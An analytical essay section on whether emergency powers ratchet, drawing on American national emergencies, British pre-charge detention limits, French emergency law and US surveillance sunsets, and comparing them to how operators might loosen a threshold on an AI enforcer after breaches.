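Two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule (2003), made the most direct attack on the idea that powers granted in a crisis never fully go away. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, civil libertarians gave this idea as one reason courts should hold the government to its normal constitutional limits in an emergency. *Accommodating Emergencies* argues that the theory has no mechanism that lets powers rise but prevents them from falling, and that it requires people to keep agreeing to emergency measures without noticing that earlier ones became permanent.

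Posner and Vermeule suggest that changes in technology and population over the same decades may instead explain the growth of presidential power. They add that individual rights have expanded over the long run, which is hard to reconcile with a steady loss of constitutional protection. They also say it isn't clear that a ratchet would be bad if the powers it preserved were worth having.

Asking for a mechanism is reasonable, and several of Higgs's candidates don't supply a good one. Bureaucrats defend their agencies, but other interests defend the arrangements that a new agency would disturb. Habit preserves whatever is already in place, so it should have preserved the old limit too, and inertia alone doesn't explain why limits would loosen more easily than they tighten.

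But limits can ratchet even if inertia resists change equally in both directions, as long as most shocks push the same way. A war is strong enough to overcome habit and opposition. Peace usually brings no comparable event to push the limit back, so it stays where the war left it. This also explains why rationing and price control were exceptions. People encountered them every day in the shops, which created pressure for repeal.

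In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, a response to Posner and Vermeule, law professor Mark Tushnet (2004) accepts that the evidence for ratchets is weak but suggests a different account of what happens in an emergency. Officials often want more power beforehand but can't get it because of opposition. A crisis weakens the opposition, and the officials then use public fear, and probably exaggerate the threat, to get the policies they already wanted. This can happen without anyone panicking or learning anything new.

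Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, agree that emergencies make new policies possible, but object to the assumption that the policies will be bad. The Civil War led to the end of slavery, the Depression to social security, and the First World War to votes for women. (They also credit that war with creating the income tax, which Congress had introduced in 1913.) They also discuss Tushnet's distinction between two effects of an emergency. It can give people new information, as the September 11 attacks did by showing that hijackers might be willing to die and able to fly the plane, or it can simply remove political obstacles.

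This is a good defense of emergency lawmaking, but it weakens their earlier argument. Every reform on their list outlasted the crisis that produced it, and bad emergency laws could presumably last for generations too. Tushnet's distinction between new information and fewer obstacles is more useful here, because it is close to the distinction between a recalibration and a ratchet.

David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer and law professor, criticized the pair's wider position in *No Reason to Believe* (2008), a review of their book *Terror in the Balance*. He argued that governments can be expected to overreact in emergencies, since the burden tends to fall on foreigners and minorities with little political influence. In earlier work he had also defended the value of court rulings that arrive after a crisis. In 1866, for example, a year after the Civil War, the Supreme Court ruled that the military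 could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. The ruling came late for people already convicted, but it set a limit for the next emergency, so legal precedent can also work against a ratchet.

Vermeule (2008) later stated the disagreement more precisely. He writes that everyone accepts that governments usually gain authority in an emergency, and that the question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. This question doesn't cover whether the authority is still justified years later. A power might be right in 1943 and excessive in 1953, and the ratchet theory is mainly about powers that remain after the emergency has ended.

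The evidence supports a weaker version of the thesis, in which a crisis can move a limit that people would otherwise have left alone, and the limit then tends to stay in its new place unless someone it harms can force a change. The strong version is hard to maintain because crises don't regularly enlarge government, and many emergency powers end when the emergency does.

### Which mechanisms could reach a technical setting

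A few operators control an enforcer's quantile threshold, q, so some of the society-wide forces that kept wartime measures in place would matter much less. Millions of people would not have grown used to q as they did to wartime tax rates, and a divided legislature would not have to repeal a statute to restore it. Lowering q would not automatically create a new agency with a payroll to defend, although one could grow up around it. If a looser enforcer intercepts more shipments, the customs service may hire staff to handle the extra cases and cite the higher figures when it asks for money.

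Tushnet's mechanism applies easily to a small engineering team. Some of the engineers may have thought from the beginning that q = 0.1 was too cautious. In a national government they would have to win over a legislature, but in a team of six they may only need to persuade two colleagues after a bad week. A breach gives them that chance even if the team learns nothing new from it about how reliable the scoring is.

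A small group would also get used to a new level, perhaps faster than a country would. After a year at 0.05, that setting would seem normal, and going back to 0.1 would look like giving up half of the enforcer's power to catch a well-hidden shipment. Staff turnover would make this worse, because operators who arrived after the change would never have worked with the old limit and might not know why the designers chose it.

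The meeting that approved 0.05 would set a precedent even without a court ruling. Operators could cite its minutes at the next breach, even if they had put q back to 0.1 in the meantime, just as Congress could rely in 1940 on the 1918 ruling that upheld the draft. An inspection effect is also likely, since an inquiry into one missed shipment may turn up other smuggling routes that nobody had been watching. Those routes could be a sound reason to keep the looser setting, or only a new justification for a decision already made.

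Posner and Vermeule's point about rationality applies more strongly to an AI enforcer's operators than to an electorate. A handful of operators can remember what happened after the last breach, see the pattern and agree in advance to reverse the next change. Reversing it is also technically trivial, because they only have to type in the old number. But they would lack the pressure that ended rationing. Almost everyone in Britain knew that they couldn't buy more meat because of the ration book, but a hospital facing a slightly higher chance of losing its supplier would not know that anyone had changed q.

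## American national emergencies that are renewed every year

A written rule can end an emergency power on a fixed date, even if nobody presses for it to end. The United States adopted such a rule in 1976, but the rule lets presidents renew their own powers. About 50 national emergencies are now in force, and the oldest dates from 1979.

### Four forgotten emergencies

Congress has passed many laws that give the president extra powers only during a national emergency. Declaring an emergency therefore loosens the limits on the presidency, and ending it restores them. Until the 1970s, a declaration had no end date. Goitein (2022) recounts in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* how Senator Charles Mathias discovered that an emergency from 1950 was still in force. President Truman had declared it at the start of the Korean War, and the government was by then using it to fight in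 Vietnam.

A special Senate committee formed in 1973 found three more national emergencies. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the banking crisis of 1933, and Richard Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the dollar in 1971. To learn what powers these emergencies gave the president, the committee had to search all of federal law. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025), the only searchable database was at an Air Force facility in Colorado, where the committee looked for words such as "emergency" and "insurrection". It catalogued about 470 provisions, which allowed a president to seize property, take control of transport and communications, and impose martial law, among other things.

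### Three safeguards

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies, after a two-year delay. For new emergencies, it requires the president to publish the declaration and name the laws he intends to use. It also included three safeguards against permanent emergencies:

1. **Expiry.** An emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.
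2. **Termination by Congress.** A majority in both houses could end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature.
3. **Review.** Every six months, Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

If a president renewed an emergency without good reason, Congress would have to look at it within six months, and a simple majority could end it.

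The Act does not define an emergency. An early draft required the president to find that a declaration was essential to the country's defense, safety or well-being. Goitein explains that a Senate committee removed this wording because it seemed too broad. The committee expected the laws that grant each power to set narrower tests, but most of them don't.

### Renewal by the president

Under the first safeguard, expiry, the person who holds the power decides whether to keep it. Goitein says Congress meant renewal to be the exception, but it has become the default.

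The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the policy institute where Goitein works, shows that emergencies rarely end by expiring. As of June 24, 2026, it included 47 emergencies that presidents had declared or renewed within the previous year. Presidents have renewed those 47 about 600 times in total. That figure excludes emergencies that presidents chose to end, but only about five on the whole list seem to have ended because a president let the year run out. In at least two of those five cases, another emergency already dealt with much the same subject.

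A president can renew a national emergency with very little effort. President George W. Bush declared one on September 14, 2001, three days after the September 11 attacks. In a notice dated August 29, 2025, President Trump extended it into a twenty-fifth year because, he wrote, "the terrorist threat continues" (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks*, 2025). The law professor Michael McConnell notes in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that every president since Bush has extended this emergency.

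A president who lets an emergency lapse risks the same blame as an official who restores an enforcer's old limit, and also loses powers that might be useful later. If an enforcer's operators could renew a looser q themselves, they could always justify it by writing that smuggling continues.

Presidents can also use an emergency that stays in force for new purposes. Bush used the 2001 declaration to call up reservists for the war in Iraq, and Trump used it in 2017 to address a shortage of Air Force pilots. Truman's Korean War emergency was likewise used for the war in Vietnam. Goitein accepts that a crisis can change conditions permanently, but argues that Congress should then pass a new law. That would turn a temporary loosening into an open recalibration, with Congress voting on whether the old limit had been wrong.

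Even a missed deadline may have no effect. According to the Brennan Center, one of the Iran emergencies lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. Trump then continued it as usual.

### How the Supreme Court weakened Congress's veto

The second safeguard lasted until 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let one house of Congress overturn a decision to allow a foreigner to stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who can veto it.

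The reasoning in *Chadha* also applied to concurrent resolutions, so Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution instead, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Deeks and Eichensehr, in *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*, find it ironic that laws meant to restrain presidents now help them act without resistance. Congress had granted broad powers on the understanding that it could take them back by a simple majority, but after *Chadha* the president kept the powers without that condition.

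In February 2019, Trump declared an emergency at the border with Mexico so that he could build a wall with money Congress had refused to give him. Goitein calls this an unprecedented abuse because the situation there had not suddenly worsened. The Border Patrol had recorded about 400,000 illegal crossings in 2018, compared with 1.64 million in 2000. Trump said, "I didn't need to do this," and explained that he wanted to build the wall faster.

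The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those votes would have been enough to end it under the Act as first written. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress passed a second resolution in September, but Trump vetoed that too, and the Senate failed to override him.

The border emergency ended only when a new president took office. Trump renewed it on January 15, 2021, and Joe Biden terminated it five days later, on his first day in office. Trump declared it again on the first day of his second term in 2025 and renewed it in January 2026.

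### Reviews that Congress did not hold

Congress neglected the third safeguard from the beginning. Goitein calculated in 2022 that it should have met almost 90 times to review the emergencies in force. Before 2019, members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency. It targeted the 2005 declaration that suspended wage rules for rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, and Bush revoked the declaration before Congress could vote.

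*Chadha* partly explains this neglect, since few members would want to spend time on a vote that a veto could cancel. But Congress also skipped reviews between 1979 and 1983, when a simple majority could still have ended an emergency. The Act set no penalty for missing a review, and an emergency continued whether or not Congress reviewed it.

The Katrina case suggests that even a threatened vote may have some influence. More recent attempts have achieved less. Deeks and Eichensehr describe a 2025 resolution to end the emergency that Trump had used to justify tariffs on Canada. The Senate passed it, but the House never voted on it.

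### How many emergencies are in force

Published counts of national emergencies differ slightly. Federation of American Scientists (2021) gave a total of 38 in February 2021, Goitein counted 41 in May 2022, and The Preamble counted 48 in 2025. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports a Brennan Center count of 51 on November 5, 2026. The Brennan Center's June list is consistent with a total of about 50. It includes 47 emergencies that were recently declared or renewed and six from 2024 and 2025 with no recorded renewal or end.

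The oldest is the emergency President Carter declared in November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The original reason for it passed when the hostages came home in January 1981. Presidents have kept renewing it because, they say, relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. These later reasons have some substance.

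As of June 2026, the 47 emergencies had been in force for an average of 13 years, and 24 of them for more than ten years. The Brennan Center's *President Has Extraordinary Authority Under Emergency Declarations That Have Gone Unchecked* (2018) gives an average duration of 9.6 years, but it includes emergencies that had ended as well as those still in force.

These numbers make the ratchet look stronger than it is, because most of the emergencies exist to support economic sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president block foreign property and transactions, but only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Of the 75 declarations Goitein counted in 2022, 68 were wholly or mainly for sanctions. Presidents often intend sanctions to last for years, and Congress has accepted this for decades.

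The declaration has become a formality in many of these cases. When President Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela in 2015, his adviser Ben Rhodes said that the government did not consider Venezuela a threat to national security, and explained that "we, frankly, just have a framework for how we formalize these executive orders". A permanent sanctions law would probably be more honest than an emergency renewed every year, but it might not give the president much less power.

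Goitein found that presidents had shown considerable restraint in using emergency powers for purposes other than sanctions. They mostly declared emergencies after sudden events such as hurricanes and epidemics, and usually ended them or let them expire when the threat had passed. Nearly 70% of the powers available in an emergency had never been used. The rule's safeguards were weak enough to allow far worse results, so custom must have helped restrain presidents.

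That custom has since weakened. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis published in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 from the first 13 months of Trump's second term. Lawfare, a legal website, found that he was on course to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as the average for a presidential term this century.

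### The tariff ruling of 2026

In April 2025, Trump declared an emergency over America's trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. When importers challenged the tariffs, the government argued that courts could not examine whether the emergency was real. The Preamble quotes a judge who asked, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?"

The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on narrower grounds, holding on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not authorize a president to impose tariffs. EconoTimes notes that the ruling left the law's other sanctions powers intact. The same day, Trump signed an order ending tariffs he had imposed under the law.

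The Court restored one limit on a president's emergency powers, but the emergency remained in effect. Trump renewed the trade emergency on March 24, a month after he lost the power he had declared the emergency to use. The renewal may have had a practical purpose, because another order had continued the suspension of duty-free entry for small parcels. It also lets the president use the emergency for any other measure that IEEPA allows.

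Learning Resources, the company the case is named after, sells educational toys and had to pay tariffs on its imports. It knew exactly what the loosened limit was costing it, as shoppers did under rationing, and it could challenge the tariffs in court. Most sanctions fall on foreigners, who have much less influence over American politics and less chance of winning in an American court.

### Emergencies that ended

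Presidents have revoked 32 of the 91 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, according to the notes on the list, although they replaced some with new emergencies on the same subject. Congress ended one.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on South Africa | 1985 | 1991 | The government was dismantling apartheid |
| Sanctions on Panama | 1988 | 1990 | An American invasion had removed its ruler, Manuel Noriega |
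| Sanctions on Burma | 1997 | 2016 | An elected government had taken office |
| Wage rules after Hurricane Katrina | September 2005 | November 2005 | Members of Congress had objected |
| COVID-19 | March 2020 | April 2023 | The worst of the pandemic had passed |

The national emergency over Burma is an example of how a two-way rule should work. Obama ended it when the reason for it seemed to have passed, and Biden declared a new one in February 2021 after the army seized power again.

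In the three sanctions cases, a visible event gave the president a reason to end the emergency. Several of the oldest surviving emergencies concern terrorism, drug trafficking or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. No single event is likely to end any of these problems, and the same is true of smuggling.

The COVID-19 emergency is the only one Congress has ended. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it, and he had already planned to end the emergency himself the following month. The case shows that Congress can shorten an emergency slightly when the president doesn't want to fight, not that it could end one he was determined to keep.

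### Proposals to reverse the default

Most reformers want an emergency to end unless Congress approves it. Goitein recommends a 30-day limit, after which the original declaration and any later renewal would need a vote. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set the same limit. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

The latest proposal is stricter. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Ilya Somin (2026), a law professor at George Mason University, argues that presidents have tried to turn emergency powers into "blank checks". He would limit actions under IEEPA to 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and would let courts judge whether sanctions really respond to an unusual and extraordinary threat. Somin has also written a handbook chapter on the subject with another law professor, Joshua Braver. EconoTimes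 reports that they would let a declaration last only 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and then require new legislation.

The next table shows how much support a president would need in Congress to keep an emergency going, assuming that every member votes.

| Rule | If Congress doesn't vote | If Congress votes |
|---|---|---|
| The 1976 Act as first written | A renewed emergency continues | Half of either house (50 senators or 218 representatives) |
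| Since *Chadha* | A renewed emergency continues | Just over a third of either house (34 senators or 146 representatives) |
| Approval required | The emergency ends | A majority of both houses |

The middle column probably matters most. Congress has usually done nothing, so a rule that ends emergencies unless Congress votes to extend them would have much more effect than one that only lowers the number of votes needed to stop them. Automatic expiry would also be consistent with *Chadha*, because Congress would approve an extension by passing an ordinary law.

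Sanctions are the main practical difficulty. Congress would have to vote on more than 40 programs, some several decades old, and a missed vote could unfreeze a hostile government's assets. Goitein suggests letting Congress approve sanctions as a package. That would save time, but members could renew a doubtful program without examining it. Approval could become as routine in Congress as renewal is in the White House. Some designers try to solve this problem by requiring a larger majority each time.

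A president could also veto any reform that reduced his own power. President Ford signed the original Act soon after the Watergate scandal forced Nixon to resign, when Congress was unusually determined to restrain the executive.

### State governors after COVID-19

Many state legislatures took emergency powers back. During the pandemic, all 50 governors used sweeping emergency powers, for example to close businesses and restrict gatherings. According to Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, 15 legislatures then passed laws restricting their governors, and in Michigan a court reduced the governor's powers at the legislature's request. These 16 states have about 43% of the American population.

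Some of the new laws forbid particular measures, such as closing businesses or restricting religious services. Others set time limits, as short as ten days in some states, and require the legislature to approve any extension. Pennsylvania's legislature could not override the governor's vetoes of bills to curb his powers, so it proposed constitutional amendments, which he could not veto. Voters approved them in May 2021.

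Schwab argues that governors had gained emergency powers gradually over two centuries and that the legislatures overcorrected. He opens with the example of a tornado that breaches a dam in Kentucky. The governor's emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them, but Kentucky's part-time legislature might not reconvene before then. Federal aid could also stall without an active state declaration. He also objects that gerrymandered legislatures, elected by a minority of voters, can use the new rules to block a governor elected statewide.

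He would keep governors' powers but make them easier to supervise. An emergency would automatically bring the legislature into session, governors would have to report more, and legislators could change a particular order without ending the whole emergency. Automatic sessions would address Congress's repeated failure to meet. But unlike the 30-day proposals, his plan would let an emergency continue if the legislature met and failed to agree.

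Schwab, previously Pennsylvania's general counsel, has seen these problems from the governor's side. His warning is mainly a prediction, and he says researchers have not yet tested whether the new limits have made emergency responses worse. The Kentucky example is still a fair objection to very short deadlines. An enforcer that automatically returned to its old limit after ten days could do so in the middle of a real crisis, before the people responsible for reviewing the change had met.

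The state laws show that limits can be tighter after a crisis than before it. Like rationing, the pandemic orders affected almost everyone, so legislators who wanted to restrict governors' powers could find plenty of voters who agreed. A president's annual notice about Belarus or the Western Balkans gets much less attention from voters.

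## The British limit on detention without charge, and other counter-terrorism laws

Terrorist attacks resemble an AI enforcer's failures more closely than wars or pandemics do, because each attack is a separate failure to stop somebody, and governments often respond by changing the law. Britain's record is unusually clear because one of its limits is a single number, the number of days police may hold a terrorism suspect without charge. Parliament raised it from 7 to 14 and then to 28, and later let it fall back to 14.

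### A cycle of attacks and harsher laws

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, predicted that such limits would only loosen. He expected politicians to answer each successful attack with repressive laws and promises of greater security. A different group would strike a few years later, and the public would demand even harsher laws. He thought even four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 would devastate civil liberties by 2050.

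Ackerman doesn't think governments can refuse to react. Voters expect them to calm the panic and prevent a second strike, so politicians will ignore anyone who defends every right at all times. He would allow short-term emergency measures and try to stop them from becoming permanent, partly by making each renewal harder to pass. He also explains that the cycle has no natural end because nobody can say when terrorism is over, whereas a war between states ends with a surrender or a treaty.

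His essay also mentions a law that doesn't fit the cycle. In 1950, early in the Cold War, Congress authorized the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs during a security emergency. No president used the law to round up American Communists, and Congress repealed it in 1971.

### From 7 days to 28

| Maximum detention | In force from | What had happened | What kept it in force |
|---|---|---|---|
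| 7 days | November 1974 | Bombs in two Birmingham pubs | Regular renewal, then a permanent law passed in 2000 |
| 14 days | January 2004 | No recent major attack in Britain | A permanent law |
| 28 days | July 2006 | The London bombings of July 2005 | Yearly renewal |
| 14 days | January 2011 | Ministers let the 28-day order lapse | A permanent law |

The Birmingham bombs killed 21 people on November 21, 1974. Eight days later, after debating it through the night, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act let police hold a suspect for 48 hours and let the Home Secretary add five days. It would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

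Parliament renewed or replaced the law for 25 years. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed it in 1983, suggested removing the words "Temporary Provisions" from its title, but they stayed in the next two versions. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the rights of four men by holding them for more than four days without taking them before a judge. The government kept the seven-day limit by formally opting out of that requirement.

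The Terrorism Act 2000 made the temporary seven-day limit permanent, even though the limit had outlived much of its original purpose. The IRA's main campaign had ended by then, and ministers justified the law partly by the threat of international terrorism. The Act also gave suspects a safeguard by transferring the power to extend detention from the Home Secretary to judges.

According to Human Rights Watch, the increase to 14 days got much less attention than the seven-day limit, which had been debated at length. The government proposed the increase in a May 2003 amendment, which became section 306 of the Criminal Justice Act and had no expiry date. Ministers argued that the police needed more time for forensic work, for example on suspected chemical weapons.

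In July 2005, suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's trains and a bus. Arab News reports that the prime minister, Tony Blair, then asked for a 90-day limit on detention without charge and suffered his first defeat in the House of Commons. Crossman writes in *Terrorism detention without charge* that everyone had taken 90 days for an opening bid, but Blair refused to compromise. David Winnick, a member of Blair's own party, proposed 28 days instead, and the Commons agreed by 323 votes to 290.

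That vote doubled the limit, although people remember it as a victory for civil liberties. Nobody can know whether MPs would have accepted 28 days if Blair had asked for 28, but a very high demand after an attack can make a large increase look moderate. The same could happen to an enforcer's operators if somebody proposed q = 0.01 after a breach and they settled on 0.05.

In 2008 Gordon Brown's government tried to raise the limit to 42 days. The Commons approved the plan by nine votes, but the House of Lords rejected it by 309 to 118 in October, and ministers dropped it. Feikert (2008), in *Pre-Charge Detention for Terrorist Suspects*, calls the search for a balance between security and liberty an ongoing struggle with no clear solution. The limit fell just over two years after the Lords vote.

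### Why the 28-day limit lapsed

The 28-day limit fell to 14 days unless ministers made an order each year and both houses approved it. Parliament approved each renewal for the first three years, so the limit stayed at 28 days. David Hanson, who had moved one of the renewal motions as a Labour minister, later pointed out that the Conservatives hadn't opposed it.

The May 2010 general election brought in a Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition that had promised to restore civil liberties. That July it asked Parliament to renew the order for six months instead of the usual twelve while it reviewed the law. *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (2010), a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, records that the review was meant to consider how to reduce the limit, so the government had largely chosen its direction before looking at the evidence.

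The evidence was fairly favorable to reducing the limit. The Home Office's *Review of Counter-Terrorism and Security Powers* (2011) found that police had held only 11 people for more than 14 days, and none since July 2007. Nine of them were suspects in a 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Police held six of the 11 for essentially the full 28 days, then charged three and released three.

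Opponents took these figures as evidence that the police didn't need the power, while supporters said that its rare use showed restraint. In the case of the airliner plot, the Conservative MP David Davis and the campaign group Liberty argued that the evidence used to charge two of the suspects had been available by days 3 and 12. Prosecutors replied that a terrorism case consists of many small pieces of information, which they were still putting together on the day of the charges.

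The review concluded that 14 days should be the norm, although a longer period might occasionally be necessary. It rejected 21 days as a compromise that would satisfy neither side. Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor who had publicly opposed the 42-day plan, oversaw the review with access to all the papers, and Home Office (2011) reports that he found the process sound. Lord Carlile, who held the permanent post of independent reviewer of terrorism laws, had been willing to go beyond 28 days. An independent reviewer can therefore favour a longer or a shorter limit, and the published count of long detentions probably mattered more than independent review.

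An enforcer's operators would have no such count. Holding a suspect on day 15 visibly uses the longer limit, but an enforcer at q = 0.05 could have taken any of its actions at q = 0.1, because the top 5% lies within the top 10%, so no single action would show whether the looser setting had been necessary.

On January 20, 2011, the immigration minister, Damian Green, told the Commons that the order would lapse the following Monday. The debate took place only because the opposition had demanded an answer (Parallel Parliament, 2011). Ed Balls, for Labour, complained that the policy was collapsing "by default" before the government had published its review. Green replied that the law should naturally revert to what it had been.

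Balls's complaint about the process was reasonable, but the default also made restoration easy. The government didn't have to win a vote or wait for the threat to subside. The Home Office described the threat as being as serious as ever, and Green himself mentioned a cargo bomb plot from the previous October. A minister who wanted to keep the 28-day limit would have had to ask Parliament for it, using figures that showed nobody had needed it for over three years.

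### Why it stopped at 14

The expiry clause covered only the last increase, from 14 days to 28. Parliament had raised the limit from 7 days to 14 by permanent law, so when the 28-day order lapsed, the limit fell back to 14. Going back to 7 would have required someone to argue for a new law.

The Home Office review dealt with any limit below 14 days in one sentence, saying that it carried a high risk of making terrorism suspects harder to charge and prosecute. This may be true, because police often arrest suspects early to prevent an attack and then have to search computers, translate documents and wait for evidence from abroad. But the review examined the case for 28 days over several pages, with figures, and gave no comparable figures for the second week of detention.

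In the debate, David Blunkett reminded the Commons that he had raised the limit from 7 to 14 days as Home Secretary, and defended "a balanced and sensible approach". Nobody challenged him. The 14-day limit had been controversial in 2003 but was now the moderate position, and Winnick, who had led the revolt against 90 days, welcomed it. By comparison, police can hold an ordinary criminal suspect for at most four days.

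Both successful increases doubled the limit, just as the rule in the earlier model doubles 1/q after each breach, but only the second increase was reversed. Operators would get the same result if they made the first loosening permanent and put an expiry date on the second. If q went from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.025, it would return to 0.05 when the second loosening expired.

The *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* made the 14-day limit permanent and removed the power to raise it by yearly order. The government kept emergency bills in reserve that would temporarily restore the 28-day limit. According to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on pre-charge detention* (2011), a parliamentary committee considered this plan unreliable, partly because MPs might have to debate the change during an investigation without prejudicing a later trial. One change that followed, according to a UK government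 fact sheet, lets the Home Secretary raise the limit to 28 days during an election campaign, when there is no Parliament to pass a bill.

In 2017, attacks in London and Manchester killed 36 people. Theresa May, who had overseen the return to the 14-day limit as Home Secretary and was now prime minister, said she would consider going back to 28 days, but the limit has stayed at 14.

### France makes emergency powers permanent

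France offers a less encouraging example. On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. Under a 1955 law, local officials could then order house searches and confine people to their homes without a judge's prior approval. Police carried out more than 4,000 such searches.

A French state of emergency ends after 12 days unless parliament extends it, and parliament extended this one six times. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency for another six months.

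The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, but only after parliament had put versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials can set up security zones, close places of worship, and require a suspect to stay within a town and report to the police every day. They can also search homes, but only with a judge's permission. Because these powers were controversial, parliament set them to expire at the end of 2020 and required yearly reports on their use.

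Parliament postponed the expiry date to July 2021 because of the pandemic, then made the powers permanent. Lawmakers also wanted to raise the maximum length of restrictions from one year to two for some people who had served sentences for terrorism, but France's Constitutional Council struck this down.

French law therefore settled between its ordinary limits and the emergency ones. The new powers are narrower than those of 2015, and the role given to judges is an important difference. The case is an inconclusive test for a ratchet because the threat never clearly ended. Parliament did have to decide on a fixed date whether to keep the powers, with several years of reports to consult, and it kept them.

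### American surveillance laws that lapsed

Six weeks after September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. Section 215 let investigators ask a special court for orders to produce "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. Before that, they could demand records from only four kinds of business, such as car rental firms, and needed specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power.

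Sixteen parts of the Act, including section 215, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Section 215 remained temporary. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) cites eight laws that extended it, some for only a few months.

Congress renewed the law repeatedly while most of its members, and nearly all of the public, knew little about its most important use. That use became public in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency (NSA) was relying on section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. An official oversight board later found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation.

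The powers next expired after the leak on June 1, 2015, and a day later Congress restored them with new limits that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, but President Trump threatened a veto over complaints about surveillance of his 2016 campaign, and the renewal never became law. The NSA had already shut down its remaining phone records program, so the government lost less than it would have a few years earlier.

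Congress wrote the expiry clause so that the relevant sections would again read as they did on October 25, 2001, the day before the Patriot Act became law, according to a Department of Justice letter that quotes the clause. This reversed every change made to those sections since the attack, whereas the British clause reversed only one increase. However, Liu explains that the expired powers still apply to investigations that began before the expiry date, so the old limit returned gradually.

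Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is much more important to the intelligence agencies. Congress passed it in 2008, partly to give a legal basis to surveillance that had begun in secret after September 11. It allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those targets, and the FBI can search for these messages without a warrant. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

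Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. Michigan Public (2026) reports that in April 2026 Republican leaders in the House couldn't pass either a five-year or an 18-month extension, so Congress voted for a stopgap until April 30. The House then approved a three-year renewal, but the Senate wouldn't take it up, and The Washington Times (2026) reports a second stopgap, this one for 45 days. Support among Democrats collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Section 702 lapsed on June 12.

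The surveillance didn't stop, because any court authorization already in force continues until its own end date, and the court had reportedly approved a full year of collection in March (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Companies still have to hand over data. The authorization ends on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause.

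This nine-month overlap prevents a sudden and serious gap in intelligence. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). But the overlap also means that Congress could miss the deadline without much visible effect. The limit has formally returned, but nobody will know until March whether it has done so in practice.

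In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics wanted a warrant requirement first. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of November 18, negotiators hadn't decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that doing so would avoid a proper debate.

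### How well Ackerman's cycle fits

| Power | What happens if nobody acts | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British detention for 28 days | The limit falls to 14 | Lapsed in 2011 |
| British detention for 14 days | The limit stays at 14 | Permanent |
| French emergency powers | Ordinary law returns | Narrower versions permanent since 2021 |
| Section 215 | The law of October 2001 returns | Lapsed in 2020 |
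| Section 702 | Individual court orders return | Lapsed in June, but collection continues |

Ackerman is mostly right about the first half of the cycle. The Birmingham, September 11, London and Paris attacks each led to harsher laws within weeks or months, and after the Nice attack France abandoned a restoration that its president had announced earlier that day. Britain's increase to 14 days is an exception because it followed no major attack in the country, so officials can sometimes gain power without one.

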